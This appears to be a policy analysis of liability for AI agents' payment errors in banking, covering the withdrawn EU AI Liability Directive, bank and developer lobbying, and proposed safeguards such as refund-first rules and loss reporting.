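The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. A claimant would still have had to show that the company had broken a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, a court could then have presumed that it did. For high-risk systems, a court could also have ordered the company to disclose evidence.

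The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Technology trade bodies had argued that the new Product Liability Directive and the AI Act already covered the issue. Kosma Złotowski, who was handling the proposal for the European Parliament's consumer protection committee, called it premature and unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the directive, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty that would benefit only large technology companies. Consumer and civil society groups asked for a new proposal.

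The announcement came on the day the US Vice-President, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules in a speech in Paris. Many people suspected a connection, although the Commission had prepared its work programme before the speech. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied acting under American pressure. She told members of the Parliament that a directive, which each country writes into its own law, would not have produced uniform rules.

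Industry got what it wanted here, but bank customers lost less than the argument implies. The directive would not have applied to claims under a contract, so it would have done little for a customer suing her bank over unsuitable advice. It also would not have created the missing duty to give good financial advice to people who relied on a general-purpose chatbot. Rejected borrowers had more to lose from the withdrawal, because credit assessment counts as high-risk and they could have used the disclosure rule to find out how the system judged their applications.

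### Banks and AI developers want each other to pay

Banks and AI developers mostly blame each other, whereas we would expect them to ask for similar rules if they were working together to burden customers. Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026) quotes Kelvin Chen, head of policy at the Consumer Bankers Association, as saying that consumer AI tools "are not built for customer service or remediation". He expects many of these tools to have arbitration clauses that would stop customers from recovering money from the AI companies. He worries that customers will turn to their banks instead, because nearly every payment ultimately involves a bank.

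In September 2026 six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published joint principles for purchases made by AI agents. The banks complained of an "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and of disputes that leave out some of the companies involved, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). Bringing the agent's maker into a dispute would probably help customers, but a more "efficient" allocation of liability could either help or hurt them.

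Meta, which makes the Muse agent, has worked with the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards on a paper proposing an industry-led framework for agents' authority and liability. The announcement, FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026), promises to discuss how the industry can get ahead of "fragmented or rigid regulatory intervention" and is addressed to people who want to shape the safeguards "before the rules are written for them". This is the plainest statement of a lobbying aim in the record, but the announcement doesn't state who would pay for an agent's mistake.

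Customers can still bear the loss in this dispute even if neither side asks for that. If an agent sends a roofer $5,000 instead of $500, the bank can point to the shared password, and the agent's maker can point to terms that disclaim accuracy. If both defences succeed, the customer loses the extra $4,500.

American officials have been firmer about AI developers than about banks. On 15 September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, urged a House committee not to exempt AI developers from liability, arguing that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". He said the developers were asking for an exemption, but FedScoop describes the request from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That sounds more like permission for competitors to talk to each other than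 protection from customers' claims.

Bessent's opposition makes a federal immunity law less likely, but it doesn't settle who pays when an agent empties an account. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who pays in such cases, and she declined to take a position, citing "a lot of unanswered questions". Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor speaking for himself and not for the Fed, warned on 16 November that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorised an agent, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. He called for strict identity checks, limits on what agents can do and proof of consent for each action, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). In a survey by Darwinium, which sells fraud-prevention software, 52% of banks could not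 tell good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% across industries, according to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*.

### An effort or an effect?

The table sets out what each request would mean for customers if officials granted it.

| Who | Request | Probable effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| American Bankers Association, 2025 | Drop the wider reading of payment protections | Weaker protection for stablecoin wallets |
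| Consumer Bankers Association, January 2026 | Consider private rules instead of new law for now | Customers keep most losses from their agents' mistakes unless the industry acts |
| Bank Policy Institute, November 2026 | Keep agents out of accounts for now | Fewer losses, but less choice and perhaps less interest |
| Meta and its partners, June 2026 | Let industry lead on agents' liability | Depends on the details |
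| TheCityUK, 2026 | Clarify liability and extend similar rules to unregulated AI | Better protection from chatbots, with some risk of more lenient supervision |
| Lummis, 2025 | Protect developers when professionals use their tools | Lower compensation when the professional can't pay |
| Technology trade bodies, by 2025 | Drop the AI Liability Directive | Some claims are harder to prove |

This record shows providers trying to limit or delay their own obligations, which is ordinary lobbying, but not a joint campaign to make customers pay. The effect on American customers is still real and foreseeable. The Consumer Bankers Association knew that customers might bear the cost of their agents' mistakes when it described new law as possibly unnecessary. Contracts are much stronger evidence that American banks want customers to pay, because several banks have written that requirement into them.

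The conclusion could change if more of the private record became public. For example, bank executives would be trying to move losses to customers if they asked the Federal Reserve to endorse their new terms, but not if they only warned about fraud.

### Safeguards against shifting the loss

One safeguard is a right that customers can't sign away. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act already bars customers from waiving their rights, but only the rights that the Act gives. If the law treats an agent's $5,000 payment as authorised, the customer has no right to a refund, so the ban on waivers doesn't help her. Congress or the CFPB would have to create that right first. They could, for example, treat a payment as unauthorised if it exceeds a limit the customer has set with her bank. With a $500 limit, the bank would bear the extra $4,500 paid to the roofer, and it could prevent that loss by enforcing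 the limit.

In January 2025 the CFPB also proposed banning terms in consumer financial contracts that waive customers' legal rights. It withdrew that proposal in May, along with its wider reading of the payments law. Some participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's meeting suggested guaranteed rights too, but the association thought it was unclear how to adopt them without industry standards or a law.

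Requiring banks to refund customers first and recover the money later, as Britain does for payments started by licensed companies, would deal with the dispute between banks and developers. In November 2025 EU lawmakers provisionally agreed a similar arrangement for some frauds, under which banks refund the victims and can recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

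Refunding every customer could be inexpensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that one agent payment in 10,000 goes wrong and the average loss is $400. Refunds would cost four cents a payment, or $1.60 a month for a customer whose agent makes 40 payments. If the bank recovered three-quarters of that from the agents' makers, its own cost would fall to 40 cents a month. A single fault in a popular agent could make the cost much higher for a month.

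The duty would work only if the bank could recover the money. Some agents come from small companies that might fail, and a customer who builds her own agent has no company to reimburse the bank. State licences could require makers to provide a surety bond, a guarantee that pays customers if the company can't. Licensing would burden small firms. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that money transmission licences in 49 states can cost more than $1 million and take two years. A bank could instead accept only agents whose makers had signed a contract to reimburse it. Either approach might leave customers with fewer agents to choose from, but several large banks currently don't let any agents move money.

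Regulators could also publish data on losses. According to Infobae, Barr gave no figures for the attempts he described, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger justifies the banks' restrictions. Each bank could report the number and value of agent payments that customers disputed, how much it refunded and which agents made the payments. It should also report the total number of agent payments, because 500 disputes would be alarming among 10,000 payments but not among 50 million.

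Britain has tried publishing banks' refund rates for bank transfer fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator's first comparison of large banks, covering 2022, showed that some refunded about a tenth of their customers' losses and others about nine-tenths. Customers and members of Parliament could then ask why. The figures let the public check the banks' claims while the regulator prepared a rule making refunds compulsory.
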